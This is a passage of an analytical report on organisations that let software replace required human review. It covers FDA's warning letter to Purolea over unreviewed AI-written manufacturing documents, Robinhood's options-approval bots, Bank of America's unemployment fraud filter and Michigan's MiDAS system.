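Commentators disagree about whether Purolea is really an AI case. Nichols (2026), in *What the Purolea Warning Letter Really Means for AI in Medtech*, argues that Purolea had no functioning quality unit and used AI to fill the gap, so even a perfectly engineered agent would have led to the same outcome. Nichols works for a company that sells quality-management software, and the article recommends getting a proper quality system before adopting AI. Outsourced Pharma (2026) takes the opposite view, that FDA treated AI misuse as a stand-alone deficiency.

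The letter's layout supports Nichols. FDA numbered three manufacturing violations but left the AI passage unnumbered, under its own heading. That passage follows the third violation, the quality unit's failure to do its job, and cites the same section of the regulations. The law firm AGG notes in *Won't Get Fooled Again* that FDA has no AI-specific provision to cite, so the agency must charge the underlying manufacturing violation.

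Older cases also support Nichols. In 2021, the homeopathic drug maker Paramesh Banerji Life Sciences had no quality unit, for at least the second time, and no written procedures for critical processes, according to Global Key Solutions' summary *FDA 483*. By March 2022, Dhaliwal Pharmaceuticals Laboratories had released batches of a skin product without completing process validation, according to another Global Key Solutions summary, also titled *FDA 483*. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so neither firm could have learned its compliance duties from a chatbot of that kind.

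But Nichols overstates the point. If an agent had listed process validation among the firm's duties, the firm could not have offered ignorance as its excuse, even if nobody then did the work. The missing tests are also hard to classify. AI clearly did not cause the insect problem, but it may have contributed to the missing tests, because the agents wrote the specifications that determine what a firm tests. FDA linked only the missing validation to AI and did not say whether the specifications called for the tests that Purolea failed to run.

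AI most likely filled an existing gap and made it easier to overlook. An owner whose procedures look complete has less reason to hire a consultant, who would probably have mentioned validation at the first meeting. Testing this explanation would require knowing how the firm worked before it adopted AI, which FDA's letter does not cover.

This also limits what Purolea can show about undeclared hand-offs. The regulation assigned approval of the documents to the quality unit, but in practice the AI agents' drafts became the working versions without adequate review. That part of the case fits the definition. However, the letter gives no indication that competent people once did the checking and gradually stopped, as in the earlier example of the tablet maker. The required review of batch records was missing, and FDA did not report that AI had done it instead.

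### How FDA learned about the AI

FDA says the firm itself disclosed the AI use. It cites no software log, invoice or telltale phrase in a document. The investigators could see that the firm had no process validation, but they apparently learned why only because someone told them.

The AI use may not have appeared on the Form 483. The *FDA 483* entry for Purolea from Global Key Solutions, which compiles FDA records, lists missing procedures for quality control, stability and process validation, among other problems, but does not mention AI. The entry's summary is only a few lines long, so it could easily have omitted it. Global Key Solutions' *FDA Inspection 1289272* is stronger evidence because it lists the six provisions cited after the inspection. They include 211.100(a) and 211.22(d), the duty to have written quality unit procedures and follow them, but not 211.22(c), which FDA later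 cited for the unreviewed AI documents.

If the Form 483 did leave out AI, staff at FDA's drug center probably added the finding when they prepared the warning letter, using the investigators' notes or inspection report. FDA does say that the inspection documented "overreliance" on AI. If the finding was added later, Purolea may have had no written notice of it before the warning letter, and its reply to the Form 483 would not have addressed it. A search of Form 483s alone could then also miss cases in which investigators heard about AI use but did not list it as an observation.

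FDA's reliance on what firms volunteer probably skews which ones it catches. Purolea gave an answer that a better-informed firm would have known was damaging. A company that had never read its AI-written procedures, but had all the signatures and a validated process, could pass an inspection unless an investigator asked who had drafted the documents and how the reviewer had checked them.

### How much review is enough

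Purolea told FDA that it had stopped making drugs. FDA wrote that if the firm resumes production and uses AI for CGMP work, an authorized person in the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". FDA also advised the firm to hire a qualified consultant to audit its whole operation. The agency asked how Purolea would verify the quality of products still on the market, but it did not ask for a list of the AI-written documents or a fresh review of each one, perhaps because production had ended.

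An owner could authorize someone who knows as little about the rules as the owner does, and that person could approve the same incomplete procedures. Michael Davis, then acting director of FDA's drug center, later described a stricter test in remarks quoted in Health Law Advisor's *FDA Warns Against Over-Reliance on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing*. He said that the reviewer must be an expert and must clear the output before anyone acts on it. Davis became the center's permanent director in September (RAPS, 2026), but an official's remarks do not bind firms as a regulation does.

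The Health Law Advisor article objects that FDA has not said how much review it expects. If a firm could review less as it gathered evidence that its AI tool was reliable, it would have a reason to invest in better tools. Without a standard for review, quality staff who might be held responsible for a violation have a strong reason to check everything at length, and the firm saves much less time than it hoped.

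Under FDA's wording, a review has to ensure that the documents are accurate and compliant, so a quick signature on a procedure that omits a legal requirement would fail. But the wording doesn't specify how much effort a review takes, so it wouldn't help a manager decide whether a reviewer needs ten minutes or two days for a master production record.

Pharmaceutical Technology's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026) proposes reviewing documents in proportion to their risk, following ICH Q9(R1), an international guideline on quality risk management. A draft training outline would get a lighter review than a master production record. Before drafting, staff would gather the approved specifications, validation reports and other sources, because AI should not supply the factual basis of a manufacturing document. An expert would check the draft against those sources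 and the site's actual process, and the quality unit would then approve it. The firm would keep the sources and a record of the reviewer's main checks, the changes and the approval history, but not necessarily every prompt.

Assembling the sources first is the most useful step for a firm in Purolea's position, because it gives the reviewer something to check the draft against. Someone still has to know which sources to include. The proposal also sets no minimum review time and doesn't test whether reviewers catch mistakes, for example by planting errors in drafts. A record of changes would at least let an inspector calculate how often reviewers override AI-written drafts.

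### Later citations

Purolea's warning letter was the fourth from FDA to mention AI, by the count in NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance*, the earlier letters dealt with whether an AI product was a medical device that FDA should regulate, and this was the first about a company using AI as a compliance tool.

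No later warning letter or Form 483 citing a drug maker's use of AI appears to have become public by early December 2026. Pharmaceutical Executive's *The Significance of FDA's First Warning Letter for Inappropriate Use of AI* (2026) discussed Purolea in August, and its title doesn't suggest that another such letter had followed. On 1 September, Exponent still called the Purolea letter the first of its kind. The published summaries of two later RAPS news round-ups, *FDA warns three drugmakers for GMP issues* and *Warning letters target OOS investigations, testing violations*, mention inadequate testing, records and failure investigations, but not AI.

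FDA kept sending manufacturing letters during this period. Purolea's letter is numbered 320-26-58, and FDA's *Happy Farm Botanicals, Inc* (2026), a 1 September letter about untested ingredients, is numbered 320-26-121. If FDA numbers the series consecutively, it sent about 60 more letters in those five months. The trade press could have missed a brief mention of AI in one of them.

Global Key Solutions' *The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence* (2026) reports a more systematic search, but it ended in April. The search covered warning letters, inspection reports and Form 483 content that the company had inferred from warning letters. Five documents mentioned AI, always as one of eight or nine observations and alongside more serious, better-established violations. The only search term was "Artificial Intelligence", so the search could have missed documents that used only "chatbot", "machine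 learning" or a product name.

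## Robinhood: software that approved customers for options trading

Robinhood, a US brokerage whose customers trade mainly through a phone app, let software approve people for options trading, although its written procedures gave that job to registered supervisors. Unlike in the laboratory cases, the software made the decision itself. The main record is a June 2021 settlement with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a not-for-profit organization that regulates US brokerages under the SEC's oversight. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the findings, which have the usual weaknesses of a negotiated settlement.

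FINRA announced a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million in restitution, its largest penalty at the time. Those sums also covered outages, misleading statements and unreported complaints, so they are a poor measure of how seriously FINRA took the options approvals. The restitution appears to have gone entirely to customers harmed by false information or outages.

### Who had to approve an account

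An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset, such as a share, at a fixed price until a set date. A buyer can lose the whole purchase price, and some sellers can lose far more than they received. The California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation's *Consent Order* (2023), part of a settlement between Robinhood and a group of states, says Robinhood offered two levels of access. Level 2 covered basic contracts, and Level 3 covered more advanced strategies such as spreads, which combine several options.

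FINRA Rule 2360 requires a brokerage to approve or reject each customer for options trading before accepting an options order. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-15* (2021) says the firm must seek facts such as the customer's age, finances, experience and objectives, then decide whether options trading is appropriate. The requirement applies even to customers who choose all their own trades. Approval must come from a registered options principal (a supervisor qualified to oversee options business) or someone in one of two similar roles. The notice quotes a 1980 explanation of the purpose of individual approval by FINRA's predecessor.

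Robinhood's own procedures also assigned approval to registered options principals. FINRA found that "in practice" the firm relied on algorithms, known internally as "option account approval bots", with only limited oversight by principals. This is very close to the definition of an undeclared hand-off, except that nothing suggests principals once did the work and gradually stopped. FINRA dated the failure to December 2017, when Robinhood began offering options, so the written procedure had probably never described how the firm approved accounts.

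### What the bots left out

Applicants reported their income, liquid net worth, employment, risk tolerance, investment experience and objectives. A bot compared the answers with Robinhood's eligibility criteria and approved or rejected the application almost instantly. It did not compare the answers with the customer's earlier applications, check whether the claimed experience was plausible for the customer's age, or look for answers that contradicted each other.

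The settlement describes a 20-year-old whom the bots rejected. Three minutes later the customer submitted different answers, and 13 seconds after that the bots approved the account. Thirteen seconds is more than enough time for a program to apply a few criteria, but this one considered only the new answers, even though Robinhood already had the old ones. Nobody asked the customer why the answers had changed in three minutes. The customer might have been correcting a mistake, but a principal with both applications and the customer's age would have had an obvious reason to ask.

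Rejected customers could keep trying until their answers qualified, much as some drug makers repeated a test until they got a passing result. Each rejection also gave the customer another chance to work out which answers the firm wanted.

### How many applications principals reviewed

Robinhood's principals did look at some applications. According to the settlement, they reviewed 20 a week, and about 500 a week from May 2021, while the bots were approving hundreds of thousands of accounts a month. FINRA did not give one monthly total that would settle the reviewed share, but an assumed 200,000 approvals a month gives a rough idea of it:

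reviewed share = (weekly reviews × 52 ÷ 12) ÷ monthly approvals.

| Period | Reviews a week | Reviews a month | Share of 200,000 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 2021 | 20 | about 87 | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,300 |
| From May 2021 | about 500 | about 2,170 | 1.1%, or 1 in 92 |

With 400,000 approvals a month, both shares would be half as large. According to the settlement, the reviewed share was less than 0.1% of accounts. The 0.04% estimate is compatible with that figure, but the two may not measure the same thing. For example, FINRA may have divided by all the accounts approved over several years or by a total that included rejected applications.

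The California order gives a somewhat different account. It states that no principals or other staff manually assisted in the approval process to verify what applicants reported, and that weekly inspections of options customers began in May 2021. The two accounts can both be true if principals sampled applications the bots had already decided and California's date refers to the larger review that began that month. The California order isn't fully independent evidence, because it quotes several of FINRA's findings, including the one about the bots.

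### Why a larger sample would not have been enough

The principals checked only whether the bots had run as programmed, although Rule 2360 requires them to assess whether options trading is appropriate for the customer.

Suppose a program approves anyone who claims at least three years of options experience, and a 19-year-old claims five. A reviewer who asks whether this customer should have been approved will notice that they would have had to start trading options at 14. But a reviewer who only checks whether the program followed its rule will mark the approval correct. That reviewer could read all 200,000 applications and still pass every one like this, because the fault is in the rule itself.

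Suppose that 1% of approvals are inappropriate and that a reviewer who asks the right question always recognizes them. A random sample of 87 applications has a 58% chance (1 − 0.99⁸⁷) of containing at least one. Over three months, the chance rises to about 93%. So reviewing 20 applications a week was far too little to protect most individual customers, but it could have exposed a common flaw in the bots within a few months. Robinhood's increase to 500 a week would have helped only if the principals had also changed what they were checking.

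A later case against Webull, another app-based brokerage, involved both kinds of failure. FINRA's *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver, and Consent No. 2021070581401* (2023) describes a programming error that let more than 9,000 customers qualify for the lowest level of options trading even though they had reported no investment experience. These approvals violated Webull's own criteria, so a check that the software worked as intended could have caught the error, but the firm did not detect it for about 11 months.

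Webull also required three years of options experience for spreads. Since customers had to be 18 to open an account, nobody under 21 could qualify. The system still approved more than 2,500 customers under 21 because it did not compare claimed experience with age. One applied on his 18th birthday, reported one to two years of experience and was rejected. Two days later he reported more than five years and was approved. The software worked as Webull had programmed it, so checking its operation would have found nothing wrong.

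Webull's procedures also assigned the decision to a principal. Its principals reviewed fewer than 100 accounts a month, even when the firm approved tens or hundreds of thousands. In May 2021 the firm automated part of the checking with an "Options Approval Check Tool", but still checked only that the approval system was functioning as intended.

### Downgrades after customers had traded

Robinhood tried to correct some approvals afterwards. Each month it downgraded accounts in bulk, reducing what those customers could trade, and in February 2021 it downgraded 39,940. At 20 applications a week, its principals would have read about 80 that month, or one for every 500 downgrades. Many customers had traded options before Robinhood withdrew their permission.

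The California order states that in April 2020 Robinhood began reviewing all options customers monthly for inconsistencies in what they had reported. The bulk downgrades probably came from that review. If so, Robinhood already had a way to detect some of the contradictions that its bots did not check for, and it could have run at least some of those comparisons before approving customers.

With 39,940 downgrades, managers had good reason to examine how the accounts had been approved. The figure is not an error rate for the bots, because the accounts may have dated from any month since 2017, and some customers may have qualified when they applied and later reported a lower income or different objectives. The downgrades also show why checking after approval is a poor substitute for the review that Rule 2360 requires before the first trade.

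FINRA found that Robinhood had approved thousands of customers for options trading who failed the firm's criteria or whose accounts contained warning signs. FINRA's announcement does not estimate how much these customers lost by trading options. At Webull, only a small number of the wrongly approved customers traded at a level they were ineligible for. Wrong approvals expose customers to risk, but the records document the approvals much better than any harm that followed.

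### The case for automated approval

Robinhood defended automated approval in a 2022 comment letter, and the practical argument is strong at its scale. If principals spent five minutes on each of 200,000 applications a month, they would need about 16,700 hours, or roughly 110 people working 150 hours each. Lowenstein Sandler's *FINRA Issues Update on Option Account Sweep*, a law firm's commentary, acknowledges that manual approval of every account may be impracticable for an online broker, but describes some manual review as useful for catching approvals that depart from the broker's standards.

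Software can also apply a criterion more consistently than a large team of reviewers. Some of the missing checks were simple to program, and other firms that FINRA pursued eventually added them. From August 2021, Webull limited how often customers could apply and how quickly their claimed experience could grow, and added checks for customers under 25. Similar changes would probably have prevented the 20-year-old's approval at Robinhood without requiring a principal to read every application.

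Robinhood also skipped human review where it would have needed few reviewers. FINRA found that between June 2016 and November 2018 the firm's largely automated identity checks overrode fraud alerts on more than 90,000 new accounts and approved them without manual review. That is about 3,000 flagged accounts a month, which five full-time people could have reviewed at 15 minutes each.

A large brokerage could reasonably ask FINRA to let software approve routine applications and send doubtful ones to a principal. If FINRA agreed and set conditions, that would be declared delegation. Robinhood instead kept a procedure that made a principal responsible for every account, though principals were hardly involved in the actual process.

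### A principal's signature at Fidelity

Fidelity made similar mistakes even though people formally made the approval decisions. FX News Group's *FINRA fines Fidelity Brokerage for flaws in approving customers to trade options* describes a system that screened online applications and passed them in batches to a principal, who approved or rejected them. Fidelity required a year of investment experience after turning 18, but before February 2021 its system sent principals applications from 18-year-olds who claimed that experience. The firm did not require the principals to consider whether a customer had applied before or had given different answers.

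Fidelity settled with FINRA for $900,000 over options-trading approvals between May 2017 and April 2022. Massachusetts fined it another $750,000 for what the state called "rubber-stamping", according to InvestmentNews' *Massachusetts, Finra fine Fidelity $1.65 million, alleging lax standards for options trading*. The state's January 2022 complaint alleged that customers' information changed between applications until they met the requirements, as ThinkAdvisor's *Fidelity Fined $1.7M for Lax Approval of Options Traders* (2023) reports.

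Fidelity's process is harder to call an undeclared hand-off, because principals recorded a decision on the applications. These accounts do not show how much judgment the principals used, since they omit the size of the batches, the time spent on each and the number of applications rejected. If principals almost never rejected anything, the screening software effectively determined the outcome at Fidelity too. Either way, adding a principal's approval at Robinhood would have achieved little if the principal had received only the latest application.

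### What FINRA did next

In August 2021, FINRA began examining options approvals at selected brokerages. In its request letter, *Option Account Opening and Supervision*, it asked firms for their written procedures, including whether they reviewed applications automatically or manually and how they compared the information customers gave. FINRA (2022) then published questions for firms to consider, including whether they compared resubmitted applications with rejected ones, made customers wait before reapplying, and tested their automated systems for warning signs in customers' answers. It also asked whether their records identified the principal who had reviewed each application.

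FINRA noted in the same document, without objecting, that some firms relied "almost exclusively" on automated reviews. It also stated that its questions did not add to or reduce firms' existing requirements. A brokerage could read the guidance as tolerating near-total automation even though Rule 2360 still required a principal's approval. The Webull settlement also leaves it unclear whether that much automation is acceptable. FINRA quoted the requirement for a principal's decision, but most of its findings concern missing comparisons and customers who should have been rejected. A firm with better software might have avoided a penalty even if its principals read just as few applications.

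The examinations ended in August 2025 and led to four formal enforcement actions, including Webull's. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Supervisory Failures on Options Approvals* summarizes a $650,000 settlement with a firm it does not name. The firm approved most applications automatically and used pop-up screens or error messages to tell customers they were ineligible. It kept no record of whom it had turned down or when, so an examiner could not have reconstructed a case like the 20-year-old's.

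As part of its own remedy, Robinhood had an outside consultant review its options approval procedures. In the 2023 order, the California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation gave the firm a year to attest that it had followed the consultant's recommendations or adopted measures at least as effective. When FINRA penalized Robinhood again in 2025, it cited failures in money-laundering controls and other supervision, including thousands of accounts opened without reasonable verification of the customer's identity, but its announcement did not mention options approvals.

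FINRA still requires a principal to approve options accounts. Its policy agenda, published on 12 October 2026, lists no proposal to remove this requirement, although FINRA is drafting guidance on how its rules apply to AI tools. A pending amendment to Rule 2360, listed in FINRA's *Rule Filings*, concerns binary options and other changes to the products the rules cover, and its title does not mention account approval.

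Elsewhere, FINRA has dropped a requirement for a principal's approval. In September 2026 the SEC approved a change to Rule 4515.01, on how investment advisers divide bulk orders among their clients' accounts. Brokerages no longer need a principal to approve these allocations, no matter when the adviser's instructions arrive. FINRA's *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval* (2026) cites the "limited utility" of that approval in an automated environment and the difficulty of obtaining it. FINRA filed the change publicly and the SEC reviewed it before it took effect on 16 November.

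## Bank of America and Michigan: automated fraud findings in place of investigations

Robinhood's bots approved people they should have rejected. At two organizations that handled unemployment benefits, software instead flagged honest people as fraudsters, and those people then had to prove otherwise. Bank of America used a filter to reject reports of stolen benefits in 2020 and 2021. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Managers in both places adopted the automation deliberately, so neither case shows reviewers gradually losing the habit of checking.

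### What the bank's investigators did

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 states through prepaid debit cards. The main record of what went wrong is the *Consent Order* (2022), the bank's settlement with the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The bank neither admitted nor denied the CFPB's findings.

Cardholders can report unauthorized withdrawals to their bank as errors. Federal law then requires the bank to investigate in good faith and, at a minimum, check its own records. The bank has ten business days to decide, or usually 45 calendar days if it credits the disputed money to the customer in the meantime. It also has the burden of proving that the customer authorized the withdrawal (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification*, 2025).

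Until late September 2020, the bank's investigators could compare where a disputed withdrawal was made with the customer's home or usual transactions, watch camera footage if the bank owned the cash machine, and question the cardholder. The CFPB did not find that they took every step for every claim, but each step could produce evidence about the particular withdrawal.

### Three indicators

On 28 September 2020, the bank began running these reports through an automated "Fraud Filter" with three indicators. If a report met any of them, the bank decided that no error had occurred and skipped the earlier steps. It also froze the account, so the customer could not spend the benefits in it or receive new ones. The freezes did not work as intended between early October and early December, and the bank imposed most of the missing ones in mid-December. From 18 March 2021, it blocked cards instead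 of freezing accounts, and customers could lift a block by proving their identity to the bank.

The first indicator applied to transactions made with a PIN that the customer said someone had stolen. According to the California court, every report of an unauthorized cash-machine withdrawal triggered it. If so, it could not separate honest reports of these withdrawals from false ones. A correct PIN is some evidence that the cardholder made the withdrawal. But California's cards initially had only magnetic stripes, which thieves can copy while recording the PIN, and victims of that kind of theft were certain to trigger the indicator.

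The bank rejected reports from more than 100,000 cardholders based solely on the filter. The CFPB put the number of these reports at about 188,000, all from customers whom the order defines as wrongly denied. The CFPB did not say how many false reports the filter correctly stopped, so these figures do not give an error rate.

The bank also applied the filter to old claims. In California it reversed more than 11,000 credits that it had already investigated and paid between April and September 2020. Each reversal replaced the result of an investigation with the filter's result. Some of the original decisions may have been wrong, because criminals can fool investigators too. But reopening 200 of these claims at random would have shown roughly how often the filter was wrong. Instead, until at least December 2021, the bank corrected these reversals only for customers who asked.

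### A decision made under load

Shortly before the launch, bank staff acknowledged in an internal presentation that determining fraud "would require a detailed review of specific accounts", but called such a review "unmanageable" given the volume. The CFPB concluded that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would deny valid claims and freeze legitimate accounts.

The CFPB published only one sentence of the presentation, and other slides may have discussed safeguards. Still, that sentence is unusually direct evidence of why the bank stopped investigating. Claims had surged over the summer, and the bank changed its method on a known date because it lacked the capacity to review them. When an organization stops checking gradually, there might be no meeting or document that records the change.

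"Unmanageable" presumably meant unmanageable with the staff the bank had. The 188,000 rejected reports arrived over about 36 weeks, about 5,200 a week. If each took an hour to investigate, about 150 full-time investigators could have handled them. The bank would have needed more than that, because the 188,000 excludes false reports and reports the filter did not flag, and because claims do not arrive evenly. A bank with $2.5 trillion in assets could probably have built such a team within months, but not within the ten business days it had to decide each claim.

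The case only partly fits the definition of an undeclared hand-off. Federal law makes the bank, rather than a particular employee, responsible for the investigation, so software may do some of the work. The bank violated the law by not investigating at all. Its managers had approved the filter, so the change was not hidden inside the bank. But the bank did not warn California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which ran the state's unemployment benefits, even though the two had met dozens of times that summer. Customers received a form letter stating that "we believe" the account or claim had been the subject of fraud or suspicious activity, although nobody had examined the claim.

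### What the bank could have done instead

Paying every error report without checking would also have been hard to defend, because some of the reports were false. In *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*, the CFPB acknowledges that thieves stole from eligible cardholders, while other criminals obtained benefits and then filed false error reports to get more. Someone could withdraw cash, report it stolen and collect the same money twice. In the class action, the bank cited an estimate by California's auditor of nearly $10.4 billion in fraudulent unemployment claims as of January 2021.

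A better response would have been to verify the cardholder's identity and investigate the disputed withdrawal as separate steps. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction* (2021) illustrates how this could work. The bank and the customers' lawyers drafted its terms with a magistrate judge's help. The bank had to stop using the filter's results and reopen the claims it had denied on that basis. It could first require customers to prove their identity by phone or at a branch. It then had 45 days to investigate, and had to credit the disputed amount provisionally if it took more than ten business days. Its call centers had to answer within five minutes on average, 90% of the time. The requirement to investigate did not cover accounts that EDD had disqualified or that the bank had frozen because of police information.

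An identity check would have stopped many criminals using stolen names, with far less work than a full investigation, but it would not have caught an eligible person who lied about their own withdrawal. For those claims, investigators would still have needed the camera footage and transaction history, and the filter could have helped them decide which to examine first. The CFPB's order does not rule out that use, because it bans denials and freezes based "solely" on an automated filter. Provisional credits would have cost the bank some money, but the law already puts that cost on a bank that needs more time to investigate.

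The bank could also have told EDD what it was planning and asked its regulators for a temporary extension, though they might have refused. Even so, its switch to direct identity checks in March 2021 suggests that it could have offered those checks earlier. After the switch, it kept denying claims through the filter for almost three more months.

### MiDAS: a fraud finding without an investigator

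Michigan faced no comparable emergency when it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The state's technology department said the system was designed to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Federal regulations require a merit employee, a civil servant hired on merit, to establish the facts and decide eligibility. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan notes this requirement in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, in a case that five claimants brought over the system. Michigan therefore fits the description of an undeclared hand-off more closely than Bank of America does, although the state's own documents had described the automation openly.

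According to the same opinion, the MiDAS software looked for discrepancies between the wages employers reported and the benefits people claimed, then sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who used the online system had ten days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. If no reply arrived, MiDAS, which had no way to assess intent, recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers produced the same finding, even when the person stated that the mistake was unintentional.

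MiDAS usually issued its decisions at night. The notices demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, faced a $28,380 penalty on an alleged overpayment of $7,095. If nobody appealed within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand letter and then began intercepting tax refunds. The agency could then take part of the person's wages.

Some of the discrepancies came from averaging. A worker who earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and is then laid off has averaged $500 a week over the quarter. If software assigns $500 to every week, the worker appears to have hidden wages in the last seven weeks, despite earning nothing in them. For another claimant, Khadija Cole, the agency found wages of $733.45 in every week between 5 April and 28 June 2014. The repeated figure suggests averaging, but it doesn't establish that Cole was innocent,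 and Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency.

MiDAS also missed documents that the agency already had. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprinted Detroit Free Press investigation, describes records that did not transfer from the old computer system and faxed forms that MiDAS could not read. MiDAS accused one man of fraud even though he had truthfully told the agency that he quit his job. At the hearing, the agency's representative conceded that the man had not committed fraud.

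### What the log showed

MiDAS recorded who or what moved a case from one stage to the next, using the word "batch" when the software did it automatically. In claimant Kristen Mendyk's file, "batch" appeared beside the steps that decided and closed the cases. These steps took place within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness who had reviewed the file still testified that an examiner had made the decisions. The log is much better evidence than the testimony, although it also shows that an employee had opened the cases.

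The judge thought the distinction mattered little to the lawsuit, because employees applied the same decision rules as MiDAS. If those rules require a finding of fraud whenever a questionnaire goes unanswered, an examiner who follows them will find fraud too. Robinhood's principals were in a similar position when they checked only whether the bots had run as programmed.

A consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended that MiDAS propose decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency automated the decision itself. Even under CSG's design, an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval, which would have made it easier to agree. CSG had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

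### What the error rate measured

The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93% error rate, is the share of re-reviewed fraud findings that the agency reversed. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), the system flagged 53,633 cases, and the agency re-reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965. The figure does not measure the share of all unemployment claims that MiDAS handled wrongly, or how much fraud it missed.

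Other reviews covered different cases. FOX 17 (2015) reports an early check of cases the agency had withdrawn from the appeals queue. According to FOX 17, the state auditor's February 2016 report covered decisions by administrative law judges. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the final re-review.

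| Who reviewed the findings | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agency staff, by September 2015 | 7,328 withdrawn from the appeals queue | 8% upheld |
| Administrative law judges, in the 2016 audit | Fraud findings that people appealed | 8% upheld |
| Agency staff, by December 2016 | 22,427 fraud findings | 93% reversed |
| Agency staff, by August 2017 | 40,195 decided by computer, not appealed | 85% reversed |
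| Agency staff, by August 2017 | 22,589 referred to an investigator, not appealed | 44% reversed |

By its final count, the agency reversed 85% of 40,195 computer-only decisions, a lower rate than the widely cited 93%, which came from 22,427 earlier cases. If all the earlier cases were among the 40,195, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest, so the first batch was probably not typical.

According to the Talent Investment Agency, which oversaw the unemployment agency, most people whose fraud findings were reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. The agency had an interest in presenting its mistakes this way, but the explanation is consistent with how MiDAS worked. The software may often have identified overpayments correctly, but it had no basis for finding that the person had lied.

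Judges upheld only 8% of the agency's fraud decisions on appeal, but they also upheld only 21% of its decisions in appeals that did not involve fraud, so low rates were not limited to fraud cases. Some of the fraud decisions that judges did not uphold also remained unresolved. The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program* reports that judges reversed or dismissed 64% of all the fraud decisions appealed and sent 22% back to the agency.

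The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator suggests that human involvement helped. But the agency did not assign cases at random, so investigators may have received those with stronger evidence. The agency still reversed 44% of the findings in these cases, a poor result for a process that included a person.

### Who had to do the checking

Both organizations saved staff time by leaving the affected people to find and correct mistakes, which they were often badly placed to do. A cardholder asking the bank to reconsider a claim had to supply supporting information, but it is hard to document not having withdrawn cash. The bank had the transaction records and sometimes the camera footage.

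California customers with frozen accounts generally had to verify their identity with EDD. In July 2020, EDD had about 1,400 staff to handle an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or nearly 4,800 each. In August it answered and resolved 1% of its calls. Until March 2021, the bank made an exception only for people whose hardship complaints reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. Customers went weeks or months without benefits, and some faced eviction or lost their cars.

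Many people in Michigan did not know they had anything to appeal. The agency sent notices to old addresses, or to online accounts that people no longer checked because their benefits had ended. Some claimants in the federal case testified that they learned of the finding only when their tax refund disappeared or a bill arrived, sometimes more than a year later. One admitted deleting the agency's emails. Those who did appeal usually had to attend in person. A claimants' advocate told FOX 17 that people took time off work and travelled to hearings, and that their cases were dismissed when they arrived.

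The Talent Investment Agency counted 4,955 fraud cases resolved through appeals, about 7% of the total, and 62,784 in which the person did not appeal. Based on the reversal rates in its final review, the agency withdrew roughly 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed. A manager who judged the system's accuracy by the number of appeals would have missed almost all of these errors.

### How each system was stopped

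As early as April 2014, a Michigan judge attributed a fraud finding to a "glitch" in MiDAS. Judges could throw out individual findings, but the decision to stop producing them was the agency's. The agency kept issuing automated findings for another 15 months, while its backlog of appeals grew to more than 26,000 cases. It switched the feature off in August 2015, after lawsuits and local news reports.

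Bank of America used its filter for a little over eight months. Customers sued in early 2021, and the June injunction ended its use. The CFPB and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, acted 13 months later. The bank paid $100 million to the CFPB and $125 million to the OCC, and had to compensate customers. The filter probably ended sooner partly because customers notice a frozen card at once.

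Compensation in Michigan was much narrower. The state began refunding $20.8 million after its reviews, and a judge approved a separate $20 million settlement in January 2024. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 3,000 people share that settlement, although *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (MIRS, 2024) reports that the agency estimated more than 40,000 people were affected. Michigan's Supreme Court had limited the case to people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud*, 2022). In the separate federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit cleared two agency supervisors because the remaining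 claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

The bank still faces a class action on behalf of more than 100,000 Californians. A judge allowed the main claims to go to trial in August 2026, according to the customers' lawyers (Altshuler Berzon, *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion*, 2026). The bank argues that new evidence of benefits fraud makes it impossible to try the claims together (Perera, *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes*, 2026).

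Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified. Under an agreement described in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency must also be able to match wages to particular weeks and delay collection while an appeal is pending. These two conditions address specific faults in MiDAS, but the ban on relying solely on software is easier to evade, since an employee could approve each result after a glance. The CFPB's order is stricter on this point because it also requires the bank to reasonably consider all the information relevant to a customer's claim.

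## Debt-collection lawyers and insurance doctors: approvals given in seconds

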